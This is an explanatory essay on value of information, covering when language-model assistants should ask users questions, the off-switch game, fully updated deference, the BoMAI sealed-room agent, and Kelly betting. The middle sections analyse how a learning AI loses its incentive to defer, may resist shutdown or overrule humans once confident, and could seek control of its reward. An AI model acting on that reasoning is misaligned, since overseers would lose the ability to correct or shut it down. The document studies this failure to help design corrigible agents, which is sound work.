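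*DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes improving a model's exploration without retraining it, by gradually changing a setting that moves it from exploring to exploiting. The experiment compares this method with UCB, Thompson sampling and simpler rules. One measure is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best option in the second half. This detects agents that settle too early, which average reward can hide. But when the horizon is short, even an optimal plan can fail by this measure. With four patients, the doctor's optimal plan does so at least 14% of the time.

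In *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, Zheng applied information-directed sampling to a language model. Gemini 3.1 Flash kept two written summaries, one of its beliefs about the solution and one of which ways of investigating seemed to work. Before each step, it estimated how many bits of information each action would provide about both. Zheng compared this method with the same model answering immediately, the same model reasoning step by step (ReAct), and a version that sought information only about the solution.

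On programming problems in obscure languages, the method raised the share of tests passed by 27 percentage points over immediate answers, 12 points over ReAct and 7 points over the solution-only version. It also did significantly better than all three at writing fast code for graphics chips. On predicting which cases the US Supreme Court would hear, its gain over the solution-only version wasn't significant. Each result comes from a single run. Nobody checked whether the model's estimates in bits were accurate, so the benefit may come partly from prompting the model to think about its methods. In a separate bandit test, regret was 4.5 to 7.4 times lower than with the comparison rules, but the program used exact formulas in that test instead of a language model.

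### When a language model should ask a question

A user who asks an assistant to book a flight to London has left out the budget, the date and much else. The assistant can guess or it can ask, and asking takes up the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the EVSI formula directly:

1. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
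2. It proposes some questions and predicts how likely each answer is.
3. For every answer, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected gain in utility if that gain exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

A common alternative, to keep asking questions until the model is, say, 90% confident, ignores the stakes. Suppose the model is 90% sure, one question would remove all doubt, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.2. If a right answer is worth 1, as in a game of guessing animals, the question is worth 0.1 and the model should guess. If a right answer is worth 10, as in a medical diagnosis, the question is worth 1 and the model should ask.

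Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model decide whether to ask, and using confidence thresholds. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The formula looks only one question ahead, which should cause problems in guessing games. If 100 animals are equally likely, *any* yes-or-no question raises the chance of an immediate correct guess from 1% to 2%. "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a zebra?" therefore have the same value, and if the penalty for asking a question is more than 0.01, an agent following the rule asks neither, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal. Information gain is correctly higher for the question that splits the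 animals more evenly. The method did well anyway, perhaps because the probabilities a language model outputs are far from uniform.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two criteria on ambiguous factual questions. When users couldn't correct the answer, a version of the agent that chose questions by information gain was slightly more accurate than the one that used the value of information. A version that asked until its uncertainty was low enough also had similar accuracy. But with GPT-5.4-mini, these versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version, for little or no gain in accuracy.

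The other test was a simulated kitchen, in which an assistant prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and some examples of other users, the method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, even though it asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

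An action can also serve as a question if the user can correct it. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of being right, and answering a question or making a correction reduces the user's utility by 0.05. Asking first always reduces utility by 0.05, while acting first reduces it by 0.01 on average. When the factual test was changed to allow corrections, only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent reduced the total number of questions and corrections. This reasoning holds only when mistakes are easy to undo.

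When GPT-5.4-mini used ReAct at any reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spends the extra effort composing a better answer rather than checking whether it has understood the request. In all these experiments, other language models played the users. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, so real users might behave somewhat differently.

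Both methods assume that the burden of a question is known, but in practice it varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats interrupting a long task as a value-of-information problem, and cites evidence that people take longer to recover from badly timed interruptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person for help. An agent can search for a missing fact itself, which leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, or it can ask and do other work while it waits.

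An answer can also be useful without teaching the agent anything about the world. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorisation among the things an answer can change, along with the agent's beliefs and the values of its later actions. If an answer changes none of these, the question has no positive value. An agent that is already certain what the user wants may still gain from asking if it isn't allowed to act until the user agrees.

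## How learning changes the value of asking a human

An assistant that asks which flight its user wants still does the booking itself. Letting the user switch it off is a bigger concession, and an agent with almost any goal has some reason to refuse, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that the value of information can give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone, though that reason usually gets weaker as the agent learns.

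### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is to get the human as much utility as possible, and it has three options:

- It can act immediately, disabling its off switch if necessary, for a utility of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
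- It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if U is not negative. Without the human, the robot would act if U is positive on average and otherwise switch itself off. Its incentive to defer is the difference between the two expected utilities:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), applied to a choice between acting and switching off. The human's decision reveals only whether U is above or below zero, which is all the robot needs to know to choose. As in Good's theorem, Δ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be on either side of zero.

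Waiting for the human is valuable because the human's decision is correlated with U. If lightning disabled the robot instead, with the same probability whether U is high or low, waiting would give a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is positive, the incentive is

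Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1, the robot would act if it had to decide alone, so it gains from waiting only when the human stops it:

| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the human stops the robot | Average loss avoided if so | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
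| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

When the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its original value, the incentive falls by a factor of more than ninety, because harmful actions become both rarer and less harmful.

Learning could produce this fall. Suppose the robot's estimate of U starts with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot watches the human make choices. Each choice gives it a reading of U with a random error whose standard deviation is also 2. The estimate's standard deviation will be 1 after three readings and 0.5 after fifteen. If the readings average 1, the robot's incentive to defer will fall as the table shows.

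Other readings could increase the robot's incentive to defer. If the standard deviation is 1 and the readings have brought the mean down to 0, the incentive is 0.399 instead of 0.083, because the robot now has no reason to prefer acting to not acting. But every useful observation lowers the remaining EVPI on average, so the robot can expect to gain less from the human's decision after learning than before.

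### Costs and mistakes

If the human is perfectly rational and asking doesn't lower the payoff, a tiny incentive is enough for the robot to ask. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 0.05, the robot still asks when its standard deviation is 2 or 1, but not when it is 0.5. The threshold is about 0.85, so in the example the robot stops asking after the fifth reading. If waiting lowered the payoff by only 0.01, the robot would still stop, but after the eleventh reading.

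Human error has a similar effect. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any beliefs about U and the human to choose wrongly with some probability. Take the simplest case, in which this probability is ε whatever the value of U. If the robot would otherwise act, it should wait only if

(1 − ε) · E[max(−U, 0)] > ε · E[max(U, 0)]

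The left side is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that the human blocks by mistake. In the example, the robot should defer to a human who errs less than 22% of the time if the robot's standard deviation is 2, less than 7% if it is 1, and less than 0.4% if it is 0.5. A robot that has learned enough to bring its standard deviation down to 0.5 will therefore overrule a person who is right 99% of the time.

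People are usually more reliable when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mostly when it matters little, and derive the incentive for a robot with normally distributed beliefs:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the gain from the human's choices depending on U, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The paper's extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

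In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot designed to be less certain than its evidence warrants is more inclined to defer to the human, but it is also less useful. The human does best on average when the robot's uncertainty matches its evidence. Exaggerating uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, because the robot becomes worse at picking one to propose.

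#### Learning preferences from messages

In the original game, the robot starts with beliefs about U that have no stated source. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the human sends the robot a list of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility function, then implements a new option, keeps the existing one, or lets the human choose.

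The human in this model has *bounded rationality*, meaning that random errors affect both the list and the final choice. A robot that is certain about the human's utilities never defers to such a person. An uncertain robot defers when the information in the human's choice is worth more than the expected loss from error. If each message carries a penalty, a certain robot won't defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it already knows the answer.

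In one version of the model, the human's errors are normally distributed, so the human mostly chooses wrongly when the two options are close in value. Suppose the new option is better than the old by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. By the model's formula, the robot defers as long as the error in the human's comparison has a standard deviation below about 0.88. At that limit, the human chooses wrongly about 16% of the time. If mistakes were equally likely at any stakes, the robot would defer only if the human's error rate were below 7%.

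Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received thirty noisy preferences and processed them in one of four ways. Three of the methods kept track of uncertainty, at least approximately, and led to similar decisions. The fourth used only the single most probable utility function, and the robot never deferred when using it. This follows from the formula, since a robot that treats its best guess as certain assigns no value to asking. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch. But the simulated robot only chose among three options, so the simulations don't test whether a trained system would interfere with a switch.

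### When the robot has learned all it can

So far, the robot could get new information only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, used this as an objection to the whole approach. The article *updated deference* calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

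Suppose humans have one of three goals, which the robot considers equally likely. If it pursues the right one, it achieves a utility of 1, and otherwise 0. If the humans shut it down, they will pursue the right goal themselves but less effectively, for a utility of 0.5. If the robot has to choose between guessing and being shut down, it should accept shutdown, since guessing has an expected utility of only 1/3.

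But the agent may also be able to stay on, learn the goal by watching people, and then pursue it for a utility of 1. Unless learning reduces its utility by more than 0.5, this is better than being shut down. Once it has learned the goal, it has no further use for human guidance. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down even while it is still uncertain about the goal.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner's definition of the value of learning the true reward function measures what is at stake. It is the EVPI with possible reward functions in place of states:

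E_R[ V*(R) ] − max_π E_R[ V(π, R) ]

V*(R) is the most the agent can achieve if it knows the reward function is R, and V(π, R) is what the plan π achieves under R. In the example, the value is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The second term is also what an agent could achieve by maximising the average of the possible reward functions. An agent that can't learn more about its goal therefore behaves like one with a fixed goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note.

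Information is useful only if the agent can still act on it. If the robot could pursue only one of the three goals no matter what it learned, the value of the information would be zero. An agent that expects to learn its reward function later therefore has a reason to keep its options open, including the option of staying switched on.

In the off-switch game, the human provides both an answer and control, but only the answer has value as information. A robot that could see which button the human was reaching for and then decide for itself whether to obey would do just as well as one that left the switch working.

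Making the robot believe that it can't learn people's goals doesn't solve the problem. According to the article, the robot has a reason to defer only if what people do depends on the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Otherwise, the robot learns nothing about the goal from their decision to shut it down. If no observation can resolve some uncertainty about the goal, the robot just averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal.

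#### The reply

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell's main reply is that a robot should start with a broad prior and become confident only gradually. It could end up certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. Even then, if the prior included a goal close enough to the true one that pursuing it would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do better than on their own.

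Russell also applies the off-switch game to the plan of staying on to observe. A robot that is unsure whether people would allow this, perhaps because it is blocking a railway line, should ask about that too. But the argument assumes that people's answer depends on the same quantity the robot is maximising. In the example with three goals, the robot expects to achieve twice as much as people would without it. If they shut it down anyway, it can treat their decision either as evidence about the goal or as a mistake. The more it has learned, the more likely it is to treat it as a mistake.

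Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning when the benefits of further information no longer outweigh the drawbacks of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. He expects the robot's final estimate of human values to be far from the truth under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write. With a perfect rule, the robot would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is mainly about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct.

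### If the model of human preferences is wrong

If the model is right, the harm from not asking is limited. A robot that would otherwise act skips a question only when the harm it expects the human to prevent is less than the penalty for asking. When that penalty is 0.05, its unchecked actions each lose less than 0.05 on average, compared with having a perfect judge check them without that penalty. Some of these actions will still turn out badly, but asking every time would lose more than it saved.

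The robot calculates the value of asking from its own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose an action's true utility is −2, but people overrate it by 3 in their everyday choices, as they might with a habit they wish they could break. They judge it correctly when asked directly. The robot assumes that everyday choices show what people want, so its readings of the action's utility average 1. After fifteen readings, its estimate has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It therefore calculates that asking is worth only 0.004 and acts without asking, although asking would prevent a loss of 2.

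More readings of the same kind make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. The robot can't detect the error from them, because they are what it would expect to see if the action were worth 1. Asking the human directly would reveal the error, but the robot no longer thinks asking is worthwhile. The doctor who gives up on a good treatment after early failures makes the same kind of mistake.

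Astral Codex Ten gives a more extreme example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. It has a reason to consult people only until they tell it that the colour is red. The AI values questions that matter under its own model, and these may not include the ones people most need it to ask.

A robot that allows for its own errors will ask more. Suppose its estimate has the mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5 from before, but it also gives a 1% probability to having misunderstood people so badly that the action is worth −10. The human's decision is then worth about 0.104 instead of 0.004, so asking is worthwhile even if it reduces the payoff by 0.05. This supports Russell's case for a broad prior. But the prior has to include the particular misunderstanding, or a similar one, and the robot mustn't dismiss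 that possibility because of evidence it has misread. *updated deference* describes what is missing as a belief that people would do better than the robot even after it had considered all the evidence. An ordinary Bayesian agent has no such belief about its own conclusions.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI still want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation.

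In one example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is of type A or type B. The six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

| System version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
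| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, and for the user to agree only when the version is 2.0. The average payoff is 1.

If the user can see the whole version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is B, so they agree if the version is 1.1 or 2.0 and refuse if it is 1.0. The average payoff rises to 1.33. It would be only 1.17 if the assistant asked every time, because the user wouldn't know which code it had. Giving the user more information therefore halves the number of times the assistant asks.

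Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user or the assistant more information never lowers the payoff if both follow the best joint plan. But giving either of them more information can make the assistant ask the user less often, as can letting the assistant send more messages. If the user ignores what they could infer from being asked, giving the user more information can lower the payoff.

In this model, less deference does no harm, because the assistant and the user share the same payoffs and the average payoff went up. But a designer who wants the assistant to keep asking, in case its payoffs don't quite match the user's, can't assume that better-informed users will make it defer more.

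If the human knows everything the AI knows, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always defers. If the AI knows everything the human knows, there is one in which it never does. A robot that has learned all it can from people is close to the second case, even if it doesn't know the whole truth.

### A mentor that the agent consults less and less

A designer can also build consultation into an agent as a rule, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of what an answer is worth. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI that, like Mentee, leaves exploration to a human mentor. It works in episodes of fixed length. Before each one, it calculates how much information it would expect to gain about the world and about the mentor's behaviour if the mentor took over. The probability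 that the mentor chooses every action in that episode is

p = min(1, η · expected information gain)

where η is a constant set by the designer. Otherwise, BoMAI follows the plan that maximises its reward for the episode under the most probable model of the world. Because the rule counts information of every kind, BoMAI may consult the mentor about things that make no difference to its reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role shrinks. If the mentor takes over with probability p, BoMAI can expect to gain at least p times the information gain, which is at least p²/η. Its total uncertainty at the start, measured by the entropy H of its prior, limits how much information it can ever gain. Adding up the episodes gives

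E[ Σ p² ] ≤ η · H / (prior probability of the truth)

The "truth" here is the actual world together with how the mentor actually behaves. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument that the marginal values of observations can't add up to more than the EVPI.

The limit allows a lot of consultation. If the prior probability of the truth is one in a million, η is 1 and H is 10 nats, the mentor could run all of the first ten million episodes without exceeding the limit. The limit also doesn't imply that consultation ever stops. If p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of p² would stay below 1.65, but the expected number of episodes run by the mentor would keep growing, reaching about 7 after a thousand episodes and 14 after a million.

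Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI, like Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Both results require BoMAI's prior to have finite entropy and to give some probability to the truth. To be sure of including the truth, BoMAI has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, which makes it impossible to run in practice. If its prior left out the truth, BoMAI could become confident in a wrong model and stop consulting the mentor, much like the robot that misreads people's habits. Its designers could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

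An agent that matches the mentor's reward may still be unsafe, because it might find a way to seize control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore put BoMAI and a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI cares only about reward within the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from changing the world outside. But this only works if BoMAI believes it has nothing to gain. It might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that somebody outside could later alter that number.

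To rule out such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues give less prior probability to models that need more memory during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI could gain by influencing the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, a strong enough penalty on memory makes the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models as close to 1 as desired. The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes, and BoMAI could act on a harmful model before then.

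The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found that successful programs generally used larger neural networks for tasks with more variables. They call this evidence preliminary and suggest next testing whether a model needs more memory when its environment contains all of another environment plus something more.

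## How a learner's rewards and resources grow and level off

As the robot in the off-switch game learns what its user wants, it gains less from asking. It also gets better at its task, and the growth curve depends on what is measured. An agent's average reward usually rises quickly and then levels off. Money that it can reinvest may keep growing at a steady percentage rate. A better-informed agent's share of a fixed total tends to follow an S-shaped curve. All three patterns can occur while the environment and the agent's options stay the same.

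### The ceiling on average reward

Learning about treatment B can raise the doctor's expected successes per patient from 0.60 to 0.68 at most, however many patients she treats. Her total number of successes keeps rising, but her average success rate has a ceiling. (The figure of 0.68 is an average over the rates she thinks possible. For any particular rate p, the ceiling is the higher of p and 0.6.)

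A simple plan shows how quickly she can approach it. She gives B to the first n of her T patients, then gives everyone else whichever treatment looks better. Compared with a doctor who knows B's rate, she loses 0.18 successes on each of the first n patients. On each later patient she loses the expected remaining EVPI, which is about 0.12/(n + 1). Her total regret is therefore

expected regret ≈ 0.18 · n + (T − n) · 0.12/(n + 1)

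If she tests too little, the second term is large, and if she tests too much, the first is. The best n grows roughly in proportion to √T, and so does the regret:

| Patients | Patients who get B first | Expected successes lost | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 0.6 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.655 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 8.8 | 0.671 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 28.9 | 0.677 |

Going from 10 patients to 100 raises the average by 0.035, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.006. The upper limit on loss that Russo and Van Roy proved for information-directed sampling has the same square-root shape, so halving the average loss it allows takes four times as many patients.

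She can do better by adjusting as she goes. Suppose B's true rate is 0.4. A rule that has to do well whatever B's rate is can never stop testing B completely, because B might be a good treatment that started badly. But it can test B less and less often. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how often such a rule must test an inferior option in the long run. Their answer uses *relative entropy*:

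D(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p‖q) is the average evidence, in nats, that one result gives against a rate of q when the true rate is p. For the doctor, the number of tests eventually grows at least as fast as ln T / D(0.4‖0.6), where D(0.4‖0.6) = 0.081. At that rate, each tenfold increase in patients adds about 28 tests of B. Each test results in 0.2 fewer successes on average, so the tenfold increase adds about 5.7 lost successes, whether from a thousand patients to ten thousand or from a million to ten million.

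The logarithmic bound applies to a fixed difference between the treatments, and the square-root bound to the worst difference for a given number of patients, T. If the success rates differ by Δ, the doctor needs on the order of 1/Δ² tests to tell the treatments apart. She loses about Δ per test, or about 1/Δ in total. She also can't lose more than Δ · T, even if she always gives the wrong treatment. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when Δ is about 1/√T, where both are about √T. For a thousand patients, the worst case is a difference of a few percentage points, which is hard to detect but still large enough to matter.

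The doctor's average can also level off below the ceiling if she gives up on a good treatment after early failures. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the best option.

### Money that an agent can reinvest

A gambler can stake this week's winnings next week, whereas a cured patient doesn't help a doctor cure the next one. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games at even odds. If the results are always correct, he should bet everything each time, and his money doubles with every game.

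Now suppose the wire is right only 60% of the time. Betting everything would still maximise his *expected* wealth, which would grow by 20% per bet. But he would have a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten bets. Kelly instead has him bet the fixed fraction ℓ of his wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate,

G = 0.6 · log(1 + ℓ) + 0.4 · log(1 − ℓ)

The best fraction is 20%. With logarithms to base 2, G is then 0.029 bits per bet, so his wealth typically grows by 2% per bet and doubles about every 34 bets. This growth rate G equals the information the wire carries per bet. Kelly proved that, in general, the highest growth rate a gambler can get from a signal at fair odds equals the signal's information about the outcome.

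The gambler can adjust his stakes to any change in his beliefs, whereas the doctor can only choose one treatment or the other. Any informative signal is therefore worth something to the gambler, though a weak one is worth very little. A wire that is right 51% of the time gives him only a hundredth of the growth rate he gets from one that is right 60% of the time.

Kelly says it is essential that the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary the amounts he bets. If his wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him stake his winnings, he should bet it on whatever has the highest expected return. With the 60% wire, he gains 20 cents a week on average, so his winnings grow linearly.

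The gambler's knowledge doesn't improve in any of these cases, since the wire is as good on the first day as on the last. His wealth grows exponentially because he reinvests his winnings, and it keeps growing only if someone continues to offer him even odds while he keeps winning. When the gamblers bet against one another with a fixed total amount of money, one gambler's winnings come out of the others' wealth, and the odds change as money moves between them.

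### How a better-informed bettor's share grows

Suppose two people bet repeatedly on the same coin. In every round, each bets all their money, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The bets go into a common pool, which the two then split in proportion to how much each staked on the correct side. Someone who maximises the long-run growth of their money divides their bets this way.

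Let w be the first bettor's share of the wealth, a their probability of heads, and b the rival's. They stake w · a on heads and the rival stakes (1 − w) · b. If the coin lands heads, they split the pool in that ratio, so the odds that a given pound belongs to the first bettor change as follows:

new odds = old odds × a/b after heads

new odds = old odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b) after tails

This is Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. A bettor's share changes exactly as one's confidence in that bettor's theory of the coin should change. If the coin's true probability of heads is q, the logarithm of the odds rises in each round by an average of

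g = D(q‖b) − D(q‖a)

The quantity g is the first bettor's informational advantage. The typical odds grow exponentially at this rate, and a share that starts at w₀ follows the curve

w(n) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − w₀)/w₀) · e^(−g·n))

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The first bettor knows this but has only 1% of the money, while the rival believes that the coin is fair. Then g is 0.0201. On a typical path, where exactly 60% of the tosses land heads, the better-informed bettor's share grows like this:

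| Round | Share of the wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 36% |
| 228 | 50% |
| 300 | 81% |
| 400 | 97% |
| 456 | 99% |

The better-informed bettor's share, w, rises by about g · w · (1 − w) per round, which is 0.02 percentage points at the start, half a point in the middle, and 0.02 points again at the end. The rise is slow at first because this bettor has little to stake, and slow later because the rival has little left to lose. Someone who saw only the S-shaped curve could easily mistake it for a record of learning, but neither bettor learns anything, so the shape doesn't come from a decline in the marginal value of information.

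Individual runs differ widely from the typical path. After 228 rounds, the logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of 3, so in about a third of runs the better-informed bettor's share is below 5% or above 95%. In 6% of runs, the share is below its starting value of 1%. Even after 456 rounds, the better-informed bettor has less than half the money in about one run in seven.

#### The market as a learner

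The market's probability of heads, or its price, is the fraction of the pool staked on heads. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so each bettor influences the price in proportion to their share of the wealth. The price starts at 0.501, reaches 0.55 when the better-informed bettor has half the money, and then approaches 0.6.

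The better-informed bettor profits only from the gap between the price and the truth, so winning reduces their later gains. Their wealth typically grows by 2% per round when they own 1% of it, by 0.5% when they own half, and by 0.02% when they own 90%. Beygelzimer and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Write L for the market's total log loss, the sum of ln(1/probability) over the outcomes that occurred, and Lᵢ for the same sum using bettor i's beliefs. Then, for any sequence of outcomes,

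L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the bettor's initial share. The proof takes one step. The bettor's final share is wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ), and no share can exceed 1. For a bettor who starts with 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, which is about 228 rounds' worth of advantage at the full rate of g. The bettor can use it up slowly or quickly, but can't gain more than that from the market's mistakes.

In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal amounts of money, and each had a fixed belief about a coin's probability of heads, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After ten heads in fifteen tosses, their wealth was distributed almost exactly like the posterior of someone who had started with a uniform prior. By the doctor's formula for B, the market's probability of heads should then be close to 11/17, or 0.647. The price moved almost as if a single Bayesian agent had set it, even though no bettor's belief changed.

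### Who ends up with the wealth

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, add the possibility that traders spend some of their money. In their main example, a trader spends a fixed fraction of their wealth in each period and invests the fraction β that remains. Each trader then has a *survival index*:

survival index = ln β − D(q‖b)

where b is now that trader's own belief. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. Thrift can therefore make up for ignorance. If the rival who thinks the coin is fair reinvests 99% of their wealth in each round, the better-informed bettor has to reinvest a little over 97% to win. If they reinvest only 95%, their share shrinks towards zero even though they are right about the coin.

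If every trader's belief is wrong and all traders save at the same rate, the trader whose belief is closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, takes over the market. The price then settles at that trader's mistaken belief, so in this case selection makes the price no more accurate than the best-informed trader.

Sometimes the shares never settle. Suppose one bettor thinks the probability of heads is 50% and the other thinks it is 69.5%. If the true probability is 60%, the two beliefs are almost equally wrong, as measured by relative entropy. In an exact tie, the ratio of their shares wanders at random without drifting in either direction, and each bettor repeatedly goes from owning almost everything to almost nothing.

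These results require complete markets, meaning traders can bet on every possible state. They also assume that the total amount of the good to be divided stays within fixed limits. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. In one of its examples, an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate the market. In practice, many risks have no market, so a large share of the wealth isn't good evidence that its owner was well informed.

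Most people who bet also have no advantage over the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online forecasting contest in which the simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of what Kelly's rule recommends, usually for the sake of caution. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as following Kelly's rule with a belief partway between one's own and the market's:

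λ · (own probability) + (1 − λ) · (market price)

A bettor can also learn λ from experience by increasing it when their predictions do better than the market's and reducing it when they do worse. If they start by giving their predictions and the market's equal weight, they can never lose more than half of their wealth. This protection somewhat slows the growth of their wealth if their information is good.

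#### A recent restatement

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, presents the link between growth and information as a general law for goal-directed agents, with compute, energy or attention in place of money. The central theorem is that an agent can't raise its growth rate by more than the information it gets about the world. Qian acknowledges that this generalises Kelly's result, and that Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved the bound for investors in 1988. The theorem depends on Kelly's condition that gains compound, which many goals don't meet.

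An earlier version also wrongly claimed that the growth rates of several agents can't add up to more than their joint information. If two gamblers have the same perfect wire and each bets with their own bookmaker, both double their money on every game. Their growth rates then add up to two bits per game, while their joint information is only one bit. Qian withdraws the claim in the paper's section on groups of agents, but a later section on limits still repeats it.

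Qian's experiments with language models test less than they seem to. In most of them, the models answered questions, and Qian calculated how fast a bettor's wealth would have grown by betting on the answers. The growth rate closely tracked the information in the answers, with a slope of 0.953 across 42 combinations of model and task. But the growth rate and the information are both calculated from the same record of right and wrong answers, and on the data used to calibrate the bets they are equal by definition. Only their agreement on new questions is evidence, and it mainly shows that the models' errors followed a stable pattern.

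A more direct test had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another. The difference between two agents' growth rates matched the difference in their information to within 0.046 nats, and the order of their final wealth matched the order of their information in four of five trials. Agents with identical information did not end up equally rich, as they should have, because some bet everything on one outcome and went broke. Nobody has independently replicated these results.

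### What a fast rise and a plateau depend on

The doctor's reward curve and the bettor's wealth curve both depend on initial uncertainty that matters. The doctor has little to gain from learning if one treatment already looks much better than the other. If the rival thought the probability of heads was 59% instead of 50%, the rival's error would be a tenth as large, but the informed bettor would need almost a hundred times as many rounds, about 22,000, to get from 1% of the wealth to half of it.

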